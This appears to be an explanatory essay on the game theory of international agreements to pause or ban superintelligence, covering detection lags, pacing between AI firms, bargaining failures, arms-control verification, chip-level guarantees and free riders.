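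A round in this model is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in any given year. If countries need a year to respond, restraint requires a cost above 0.32. If they need only a month, the chance of AGI arriving in a round is under 2 per cent, and a cost of 0.03 is enough. Quick detection and response can therefore preserve a pause even between governments that think the danger is quite small.

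Interim returns matter most when AGI is far away. If p is 0.9, a country can expect nine rounds of interim returns before AGI arrives. Suppose accelerating, alone or together, earns 0.1 more per round than mutual restraint. With a cost of 1, that is just enough to break the pause, although 0.1 is only a hundredth of the value of being first to AGI. For this reason, a treaty that took useful products away from people would be fragile. Letting people keep today's safe applications, as Scher and colleagues propose, would make it sturdier. Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is stable if AGI is unlikely enough in each round and mutual restraint earns more in the interim than mutual acceleration.

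They assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive whatever pace the countries choose, so a cheater in their model improves its chance of coming first but does not bring AGI any closer. But when both sides are keeping a ban, superintelligence becomes possible only if one of them cheats. To extend the earlier ban example to this case, suppose that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good, and that a cheater has a probability π of finishing before its rival responds. Otherwise both race on equal terms until one finishes. Ignoring any delay, a state does better to keep the ban if π is less than pD/((1 − p)W), where p is now the risk of losing control, D is how bad doom is and W is how good winning is. With a 10 per cent risk and doom as bad as winning is good, π has to be below 11 per cent. If doom is 4.4 times as bad, as it was for the government that hoped to double its country's output,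 the limit rises to 49 per cent. Both governments would have broken the ban if they had expected no retaliation.

The chance of success will also change over time, because a secret project would need fewer people and less time as computer chips and algorithms improve. If both states could foresee a date after which retaliation would come too late, they would expect the pause to collapse then, and the threat of a future race would no longer deter them now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this unravelling but explains that it may not happen, because both players would have to work out the same date and be sure that the other had done so. It would not happen if the danger were great enough to make the game a stag hunt, because neither side would then gain by racing on the critical date.

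A state could also retaliate by sabotaging or destroying the cheater's data centres instead of racing. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to sustain cooperation by threatening each other in this way. Such an attack could stop a cheater that was too far ahead to catch, but it would have to come in time, and it could start a war.

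### Keeping pace with safety research

A pause can mean slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for such a slowdown, or "pacing the frontier", so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention.

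In the model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0, a complete pause, and 1, a full race. Each firm can change its speed at any time, and its capability is the sum of all its past progress. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm passes the safe level, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may stay constant or rise as the leader moves further above the safe level. If the leader then pauses, the hazard continues until safety research catches up.

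A firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress makes its profit grow at a rate of up to α, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by up to β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with a strategy they call pacing. Under pacing, two equally advanced firms at the threshold both advance at the speed of safety research, and so never face any danger. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader waits for it if waiting is worthwhile, and then both advance at the speed of safety research.

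Whether a strategy is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
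| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing a mutual race with mutual pacing. Two racing firms advance faster by 1 − g than two pacing firms, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If this difference exceeds the hazard, both firms prefer the race. No threat can then sustain pacing, because a firm that races gets at least the value of a mutual race whatever its rival does. If the hazard is larger, a firm that stops pacing ends up worse off, provided its rival responds at once.

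The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader stays at the threshold until the rival catches up, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. When the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing down briefly even though the rival keeps racing, so constant racing is not an equilibrium.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example of the middle region, the effective hazard is 0.9 and r is 3. Two tied firms can both pace or both race in equilibrium, although pacing is worth more to each. Per unit of current profit, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4, to each firm, and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345. If the hazard is constant, racing firms have a 59 per cent chance of disaster within one unit of time, and pacing firms have none.

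To show how firms could get stuck in the worse one, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm at the threshold with a capability of 0.20, whose rival has 0.10. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins in, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The leader therefore does better by racing if its rival will never slow down.

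But the difference is only 1.5 per cent. If the rival also slowed down once it had caught up, the leader would get 0.370, so slowing down first would be worth the risk if the leader saw at least a 17 per cent chance of that. The risk would be much greater for a firm without a lead, because its rival would pass the threshold alone and the firm would fall behind without escaping the danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9, slowing down for the same 0.2 units of time would leave it with only 0.297.

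Some people have proposed that AI companies take this gamble. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading company should stop capabilities research, move staff to safety and product work, and resume if the others do not follow. Each company could instead promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that this is any easier to arrange, because it would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence that depends on strategic reasoning, which they rarely do.

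### Why safety progress, danger and patience help

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because a firm that paces gives up less speed. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so an effective hazard of 0.9 would rule out constant racing. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as the race, because the firms move into danger very slowly.

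A higher hazard favours restraint because it makes racing worth less. Greater patience favours restraint when the hazard rises during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the severe dangers that come later. If the hazard is constant, patience does not change the cutoffs. Patience helps in the ordinary repeated game because punishment comes after the gain from cheating, but in this version of the model a rival can respond immediately.

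Restraint also becomes harder once the firms are well above the threshold. While they wait for safety research to catch up, they face the same danger and their profits do not grow. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two tied firms prefer waiting to racing only if safety research will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise they keep racing, even though they would have kept to a safe pace if they had started at the threshold.

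### How long can cheating go unnoticed?

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may not know how advanced they are. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. A firm's progress affects its profits, creates danger and becomes visible to its rival only after this lag. A firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If the rival then races at the same speed, the cheater keeps that lead.

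With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, cheating is worth 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L) to a firm. If its rival notices at once, this is 0.345, the value of a mutual race. If its rival never notices, it is 0.417. Pacing is worth 0.4, so restraint holds only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. The same calculation for other hazards gives these limits:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
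|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the hazard is below 0.5, the firms prefer to race, so transparency does not help. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would not cheat even if nobody could catch it. Between 0.5 and 1, restraint depends on how soon rivals detect cheating. A mutual race remains an equilibrium at every hazard level and detection lag, because a firm that slows down alone cannot keep its rival below the threshold.

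The limit of 0.61 is in arbitrary units of time, not years. If firms discount profits at 10 per cent a year, one unit is 30 years and the limit is about 18 years. But full-speed development would then raise a firm's own profits by only about 7 per cent a year. If profits, discounting and danger all moved ten times as fast, the limit would be less than two years.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Governments would need ways to check on secret projects as well as on companies. Using a related model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that even when firms want to stop for good, being slow to detect a rival's decision to stop raises the risk of disaster.

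### What changes for states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms and apply the model to states only tentatively, in a footnote. In a disaster, these firms lose only their future profits, whereas a government would also lose its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took such losses into account. A rough extension of the example adds a fixed loss for each player in a disaster, equal to the whole value of pacing, 0.4. With immediate detection, pacing would then be better than a mutual race at any constant hazard above about 0.29, instead of 0.5.

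Fear of disaster can also make a government's threat to race less credible. In the Safe Harmony region of Roussel and colleagues' model, a government would hold back even while its rival raced, so its threat to race would be a bluff. This does no harm if both governments are equally afraid, since neither would start a race. But if one is much less afraid, it could break the pause and expect the other not to race in response. The more fearful government would need another way to punish it, such as economic sanctions.

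In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader earns more than its rival but can never win outright by disarming or conquering it. A government that believed a modest lead could be decisive would worry about much shorter lags than the model's firms do. RAND's repeated model includes a prize that ends the game, but it treats the danger as a fixed loss rather than one that grows as capability outruns safety. A state weighing a treaty faces both the prospect of a decisive lead and a growing danger, so neither model alone can show how quickly it would have to detect cheating.

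Patience matters again when detection takes time, because a cheater gains first and suffers later. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable detection lag is 0.61 at a discount rate of 3. It falls to 0.35 at a rate of 5 and rises to 0.98 at a rate of 2. A leader who expects to leave office soon may behave like an impatient firm, even though the state may last for centuries.

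Some writers have also applied the case for the leader slowing down first to the United States and China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which should increasingly give it faster research and more AI workers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless.

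This is a gamble like the leading firm's in the example. The United States risks little if it has a comfortable lead and can quickly tell whether China is slowing down too. But if China could race in secret for a long time, the United States might keep pausing after it had lost its lead.

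## Why might two states that both want a treaty fail to conclude one?

Two governments could both prefer a pause to a race and have good reason to keep the pause once it began. They might still never sign a treaty, because they would first have to agree on what each gives up and how each checks on the other. Political scientists have studied how such talks fail, mostly in work on war and arms control.

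### Why some deal should exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War is expensive even for the winner, so two states should be able to agree on a settlement that reflects their chances in a war. Suppose they dispute $100, and each would have to spend $20 on a war for an even chance of winning the whole sum. War then has an expected value of $30 for each state (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

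The same reasoning applies to an AI race, with the expected losses from a catastrophe in place of the costs of war. Let the $100 stand for everything the two states hope to gain from advanced AI, and suppose a race would bring each of them $20 in expected losses. If the leading state has a 70 per cent chance of winning, it expects $50 from the race and its rival expects $10. Both gain from any agreement that gives the leader between $50 and $90. If the race is more dangerous and the expected losses are $40 each, the leader expects only $30 and the follower expects a net loss of $10, so both gain from any split that gives the leader more than $30. Greater danger therefore makes more agreements possible, but it also gives the two states more to argue over.

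Fearon concludes that true deadlock between rational states should be rare. Even if both states prefer a race to a pause on equal terms, some other agreement should suit them better than a wasteful race. For example, one state could pay the other to hold back, or they could build superintelligence together. He identifies three things that can stop rational leaders from reaching such a deal: they may have private information and a reason to lie about it, they may be unable to convincingly promise to keep the deal, or they may be unable to divide the thing in dispute. He finds the last the least plausible.

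### Bluffing about strength and fear

If both states in the first example were certain of victory, each would expect $80 from war, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Two fully rational governments with the same evidence should not disagree this much, so at least one must know something the other does not. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, as Fearon explains, and revealing its war plans would have made Japan less likely to win.

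A government could exaggerate the abilities of its unreleased AI models to get better treaty terms, so its rival would discount its claims. To prove a true claim, the government might have to reveal methods that would help the rival catch up.

Governments also have a reason to hide how much they fear losing control of AI. In the example of the AI race, the leader would accept $31 if it expected to lose $40 in a race, but would hold out for at least $50 if it expected to lose only $20. A leader that admits its fear therefore invites a worse offer. If both governments play down the danger, each may conclude that the other would never sign. A follower might instead exaggerate the danger to persuade the leader to slow down.

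A government can be more convincing if it does something a bluffer would avoid. A state that meant to race would be reluctant to stop its largest training runs or admit foreign inspectors, so either step would be good evidence that it wanted a treaty. Proving that it is willing to race is more dangerous, because the most convincing proof is to start racing.

Two states in a stag hunt may fail to settle on the outcome both prefer even if they can talk, though Fearon doubts this. A state that plans to race would still promise to pause, because in the earlier stag hunt table even a state that races does better if its rival pauses.

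Better information does not always help states reach an agreement. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more certain of Hitler's aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, and decided that it would rather fight than satisfy him. Two governments that learned more about each other's plans for superintelligence might also find that they had been too hopeful about each other's aims.

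### When power is about to shift

States can fail to reach a deal even when they have no secrets from each other. Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 a year, and each year's benefits count 0.9 times as much as the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would reduce each state's payoff by 1 and give the winner the whole stream. The two are equally strong this year, but from next year one will have an 80 per cent chance of winning.

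If the declining state attacks now, it expects 4, which is half of 10 minus the cost of war. If it waits, it can expect only 1 from a war next year, so the rising state can limit it to benefits worth 1 from then on. Even if the rising state gave it everything this year, waiting would be worth only 1.9. The declining state therefore attacks, although an even split every year would be worth 5 to each state. The rising state would promise that split today, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger.

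Whether the two states can avoid war depends on the size of the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, waiting could be worth up to 4.15, and they could avoid war. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately, including preventive wars and disputes over strategic territory.

Superintelligence would cause an extreme shift in power if it gave one state a decisive lead. A state close to building it could offer to share the benefits, but its rival could not hold it to the offer afterwards. A treaty that stops both states from building superintelligence avoids this problem because neither gains the power to break its promises with impunity. But the terms of the treaty can themselves shift power. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands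 partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. A state might likewise refuse to dismantle data centres if it expected that doing so would weaken its position when the treaty came up for renewal.

Only one state can be first to build superintelligence, but states can often settle disputes over something they can't divide by making payments, taking turns or drawing lots. In the $100 example, tossing a coin for the whole sum is worth $50 to each side, which is better than a war worth $30. But the loser of the toss would then rather fight for $30 than accept nothing, so Powell treats indivisible stakes as another commitment problem. Two states could likewise agree to build one superintelligence and share its benefits, but whoever controlled it could keep everything.

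Powell adds that a peace can be too expensive to maintain. Suppose two equal rivals share the $100 evenly, but each must spend $2 a year to guard against cheating. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, guarding forever costs each state $40 in present value. That leaves each with $10, less than the $30 it expects from a conflict that would settle the matter. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have to be verified indefinitely, so the cost of verification could affect whether states want a ban at all.

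### Who gives up what

An agreement to stop at current levels favours the state that is ahead. If the United States and China both stopped adding chips, the United States would keep the ninefold lead in computing power that Parrack estimates. China would probably want to catch up first or to have equal ceilings. The United States would then have to switch off most of its chips or let China multiply its own by nine.

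This dispute is likely to be fiercer over a pause than over a permanent ban. When a pause ends, the state with more chips and better researchers will be more likely to build the first safe superintelligence. If both sides keep a permanent ban, there is no later race, and a lead in chips and researchers matters mainly for ordinary commercial and military uses of AI. A pause can be easier to keep than a ban, as the earlier calculations showed, but its terms may be harder to agree on.

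Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models both the bargaining over terms and the temptation to cheat afterwards. Two states can choose between two deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can keep to the deal or cheat.

Suppose cooperation produces benefits worth 1 a year. One state would get a share x under the deal it prefers and a smaller share y under the deal its rival prefers. Until they agree, they pay costs of c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount the future at a rate r. If neither gives way at once, the expected delay is:

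(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

If the two deals split the benefits 70–30 and 30–70, the formula gives these delays:

| Discount rate | Expected delay if having no deal costs each state 0.5 a year | Expected delay if it costs each state 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 1.7 years |
| 1% | 25 years | 8.7 years |

Patient states hold out longer because a better deal is worth more to them and they mind waiting less. Patience therefore delays a pause, although it also makes one easier to enforce. Greater danger shortens the delay because states that suffer more without a deal give way sooner.

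The model assumes that the states can choose between only two deals, with no compromise between them, and can negotiate indefinitely. A five-year delay could outlast an AI race. As superintelligence approached, delay would become more harmful to a government that feared losing control or losing the race, but a state that was ahead and confident of winning safely could stall until it won.

Fearon also concludes that states have no reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect to be unenforceable, so an absence of talks on AI may reflect doubts about verification more than a lack of interest in a treaty. He further concludes that when two states are equally powerful, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the state that gets less has more to gain by cheating.

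### Paying the follower in technology

The leader can settle the argument over terms by compensating the follower. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them, and in return the nuclear powers agreed to share civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps to pass on the knowledge. About 40 countries can develop nuclear weapons but only nine have done so, which the treaty and alliances both help to explain.

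In the AI version, the follower gives up the most dangerous line of research and the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Money would not work as well. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the follower could no longer catch up, and the follower would foresee this. If the leader paid everything at once, the follower could take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the agreement, so the bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

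Whether the two can strike this bargain depends on how far the follower trails the leader. When small, near-term advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the follower to stay out of the race if the follower is far enough behind. When such advances are worth more and the prize for coming first is large, the follower must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Under some conditions, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

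The leader could keep developing the most powerful systems under this bargain, so it would not amount to a ban. The leader would have less reason to hurry but could still lose control of them. The two states would also have to separate technology that is safe to share from technology that would help the follower build superintelligence. This may be harder than separating reactors from bombs, and critics of the nuclear bargain argue that even civilian reactor programmes have helped spread weapons technology.

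### Enough inspection, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms treaties is that inspectors who can rule out cheating may also learn things that would help their own state win a war. States often say instead that they cannot sign because the other side would cheat. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not building weapons by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and inspectors cost far less than an arms race.

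In their model, state B could secretly arm, and state A wants to stop it. A offers B a better settlement of their disputes if B does not arm. Satellites and spies give A some chance of catching B, and B can raise that chance by admitting inspectors. But what the inspectors see may also improve A's prospects in a war or an arms race. A deal can work only if A is likely enough to catch cheating that B would not try it, and A does not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

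Suppose peace is worth 10 in total. In a conflict, A would get 5.5 and B would get 3, but B would get 8 if it had armed first. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, and each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A needs at least a 49 per cent chance of catching B in each period, according to Coe and Vaynman's formulas. Suppose satellites and spies give A only a 30 per cent chance. Inspections can raise that chance, but they may also shift some of the value of a conflict from B to A. The table shows the result for different amounts of this leakage.

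| Value shifted to A by each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Lowest chance of detection that deters B | Highest chance of detection that is safe for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | No limit |
| 0.1 | 53% | 91% |
| 0.2 | 59% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 50% |

In the top row, inspections reveal only cheating, and the states can always find a deal. Coe and Vaynman show that this holds however tempting it is to cheat. As inspections reveal more, the safe limit on inspections falls. A also needs a higher chance of detecting cheating, because inspections weaken B's position and so give B more to gain from arming. In the bottom row, no level of inspection satisfies both requirements, so the states cannot reach a deal even though both would benefit from one.

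Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three very different settings. One is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

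Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see, but not armies or air forces. Inspectors could have checked armies and air forces too, but Britain feared that inspections would reveal how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have made Britain's promise to defend France look worthless.

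An American proposal in 1964 to freeze missile numbers failed, but satellites later made a similar agreement possible without inspections. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The eventual treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

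These arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Other obstacles might have blocked a deal anyway, so the problem may not have caused all of that spending. Coe and Vaynman also chose their cases for variety rather than at random. But the Cold War cases are good evidence, because agreement became possible when better satellites or less revealing inspections eased the problem.

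AI could worsen the risk that inspections expose a state's secrets. Inspectors at a missile factory might learn about other weapons, but inspectors at an AI laboratory might learn how to build the system that the treaty restricts, or how to sabotage the data centre.

### Does AI fall in a dead zone?

How much inspectors have to see depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the fact that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states do not want to give up the civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would need to examine code and training data. AI is also used so widely in the economy and the armed forces that such inspections would expose many other secrets. Nuclear technology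 is easier to inspect because it occupies a few specialised sites, and an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's army. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Members would digitally watermark military systems, run them on distinct hardware and require them to give reasons people can check. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy its military AI. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of markets. American chemical firms, for example, accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

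Civilian and military versions of a technology can become harder or easier to tell apart over time. Vaynman and Volpe count aircraft among the technologies where the two are easy to distinguish, but in the 1920s and 1930s governments gave up on limiting air forces partly because factories could easily switch from making airliners to making bombers. States could therefore make military AI easier to recognise by building it differently from civilian AI.

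But the cartel would do little to prevent human extinction from AI. A company's research system could escape human control as easily as a military one, even if everyone could tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that the cartel would work only if nobody could gain a large or lasting advantage by cheating, and if the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its adversaries. Many people want a treaty on superintelligence because they doubt these conditions hold.

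### Monitoring computing power

A treaty against superintelligence could avoid the problem of telling civilian from military AI by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have verified that ban without inspections, but it would have severely harmed the civilian economy. A limit on the largest AI training runs would do much less economic harm if people could keep today's applications. The parties would then have to check how much computing power each developer used, and for what kind of training, but not what the finished system was for.

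States could monitor several parts of large-scale computing. The most advanced chips come from specialised factories, and large data centres are hard to hide. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international register of chip factories, powerful AI chips and the data centres that hold them. National intelligence agencies would look for unregistered ones.

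Counting chips does not show what the chips are doing. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose attaching a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor could produce verifiable statements about what the chip had done, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In principle, a rival could learn that a training run stayed within the limits without seeing the model or its data, much as the sensor at the missile factory identified banned missiles without revealing the others. If this works, Vaynman and Volpe are wrong that verification must expose the most valuable secrets.

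However, a state that hid a flaw in the processor's design might be able to shut down its rival's chips. Rivals could guard against this by designing the processor together and justifying each choice to one another. They could also put two processors on each chip, one from each side, and have the chip lock if the two gave different results. Both states would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that each could build its own, one inside the other.

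Inspectors would also have to make sure that factories followed the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking one finished device in a thousand for detailed examination. If the examination always detects tampering, the chance of discovery is 63 per cent for a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and more than 99 per cent for a batch of 5,000. One of the governments in the earlier ban example would cheat only if it had at least an 11 per cent chance of success. If that government faced no other obstacle, this check would deter it from any project that needed more than about 2,200 compromised devices. Examining one device in a hundred would reduce that number to about 220.

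These checks are much better at preventing the training of a huge new model than the theft of an existing one, since a thief might need to compromise only one device. They would also miss chips from a secret factory. States would have to register or retire existing powerful chips that lack guarantee processors, and some small clusters would probably go unregistered. Aarne and Petrie accept this because they think the most powerful models, which need the most chips, pose the greatest danger.

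They also model whether states would keep an agreement based on this hardware, and conclude that it could be stable under reasonable assumptions. But the model treats each state's choices and their outcomes as binary, so it cannot represent a state that cheats a little or gains a partial lead.

Commercial products already contain security processors and tamper-resistant hardware, and open-source projects such as OpenTitan have developed designs that outsiders can examine. Manufacturers also routinely test finished chips for faults. But commercial security hardware usually only has to resist attackers much weaker than a hostile government, and physical protection against tampering is less mature than cryptography. The complete system remains a proposal. It would need a design that rival states trust, joint oversight of factories and an international register.

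Even with a working system, the parties would still have to bargain over which chips to count and how much computing power to allow, and then revise those limits as technology improved. A limit that was safe one year might be too high the next if better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Each revision would give the leader and the follower a new chance to argue over who should give up more.

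## Can a treaty work if some countries stay out?

A treaty between the United States and China would bind the two countries closest to superintelligence, but others could keep developing it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Many treaties suffer from free riders, countries that benefit without contributing. Countries may be less tempted to free ride on this treaty, because one that stays out and builds superintelligence also endangers its own people.

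### Total effort and the weakest link

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by how many countries have to help (Anomaly 2009, *Book Review*). Some depend on total effort. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up wherever countries make them, so a small country like Monaco can stay out with little effect. Others depend on the weakest link. Polio eradication, for example, fails if a single country doesn't eliminate the disease. Others need only a single best effort, such as one country's missile system for deflecting asteroids.

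If one uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, preventing extinction is a weakest-link good, meaning that every country able to build such an AI must hold back. Suppose ten countries could build superintelligence, and it would certainly be fatal. Each country gives up 1 unit of benefit by stopping its own developers, and survival is worth 10 units to it. If the other nine stop their developers, the tenth gets 9 by joining them and 0 by staying out, so it has no reason to free-ride.

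If any of the ten countries fails to do its part, the others' efforts are wasted. Suppose success is worth ten times the effort to each country, and each of the other nine has an independent probability q of doing its part. A country should then do its own part only if 10q⁹ is greater than 1, which requires q to be above 77 per cent. With only one other country, q would need to be above 10 per cent. This game is a stag hunt, and each country needs more confidence in the others as the number of countries grows.

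*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people in laboratory experiments free-rode least when the result depended on the smallest contribution and most when it depended on the largest. Research on controlling superintelligence may be a good of the second kind, because one country's solution could serve everyone. Countries might therefore keep a ban and still spend too little on the research that would let them lift it.

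If superintelligence might not be fatal, an outsider also has something to gain from building it. By the earlier formula for a ban, the outsider would build if it thought the risk low enough relative to the prize. It can have less reason to hold back when other outsiders are already building, because its own project then adds less to the total risk. Suppose each project has an independent 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. The first outsider to build raises the risk from zero to 10 per cent. If four are already building, the risk is 34 per cent, and a fifth raises it to 41 per cent, an increase of less than 7 percentage points.

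### Why large coalitions fall apart

Barrett's best-known results concern goods that depend on total effort. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that nobody could force them to keep. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) gives a numerical example of his model. Ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut is worth 10 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/8.

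A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because the next unit would cost it more than the 10 it would gain. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so each member cuts 120 units in a treaty of three and 400 in a treaty of ten.

| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
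| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If all ten countries belong, each gets 20,000, but a country that left would get 32,600 as the only outsider. Countries gain by leaving until only three remain. A fourth would not join them, because it would get 5,600 instead of 6,200. This stable three-country treaty achieves only 12 per cent of the possible gain.

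In another version of the model, each further cut in pollution brings less benefit than the last, and a large treaty can be stable if cuts are cheap. Suppose ten countries acting alone would remove 99 per cent of a pollutant, and a treaty among all ten would remove 99.9 per cent. If members anticipate how outsiders will react, no country gains by leaving, because the other nine would cut less and the country that left would have to cut more. But the treaty would raise the countries' total payoff by less than 0.01 per cent.

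Countries have the most to gain from cooperation when each would do little alone, but that is also when they have the most to gain from free-riding. Only severe punishment would deter free riders, and it usually hurts the punishers too. Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating, but *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) argues that this assumes countries cannot renegotiate. In practice they could agree to drop a punishment that hurt them all, so full cooperation among three or more countries may be impossible.

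This result does not apply directly to a ban on superintelligence, since an outsider that builds it may destroy what the treaty protects. It applies better to enforcing the ban, because every country benefits when another pays for inspectors, gives up chip sales or confronts a hold-out. Smallpox eradication, a weakest-link good because it required every country to eliminate the disease, ran into a similar difficulty. Some poor countries could not do so without help, and others were slow to pay for it even though the benefits were more than 400 times the costs. Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the effort very nearly failed, although theory suggested that free-riding should not have threatened it.

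### How the Montreal Protocol got everyone to join

In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

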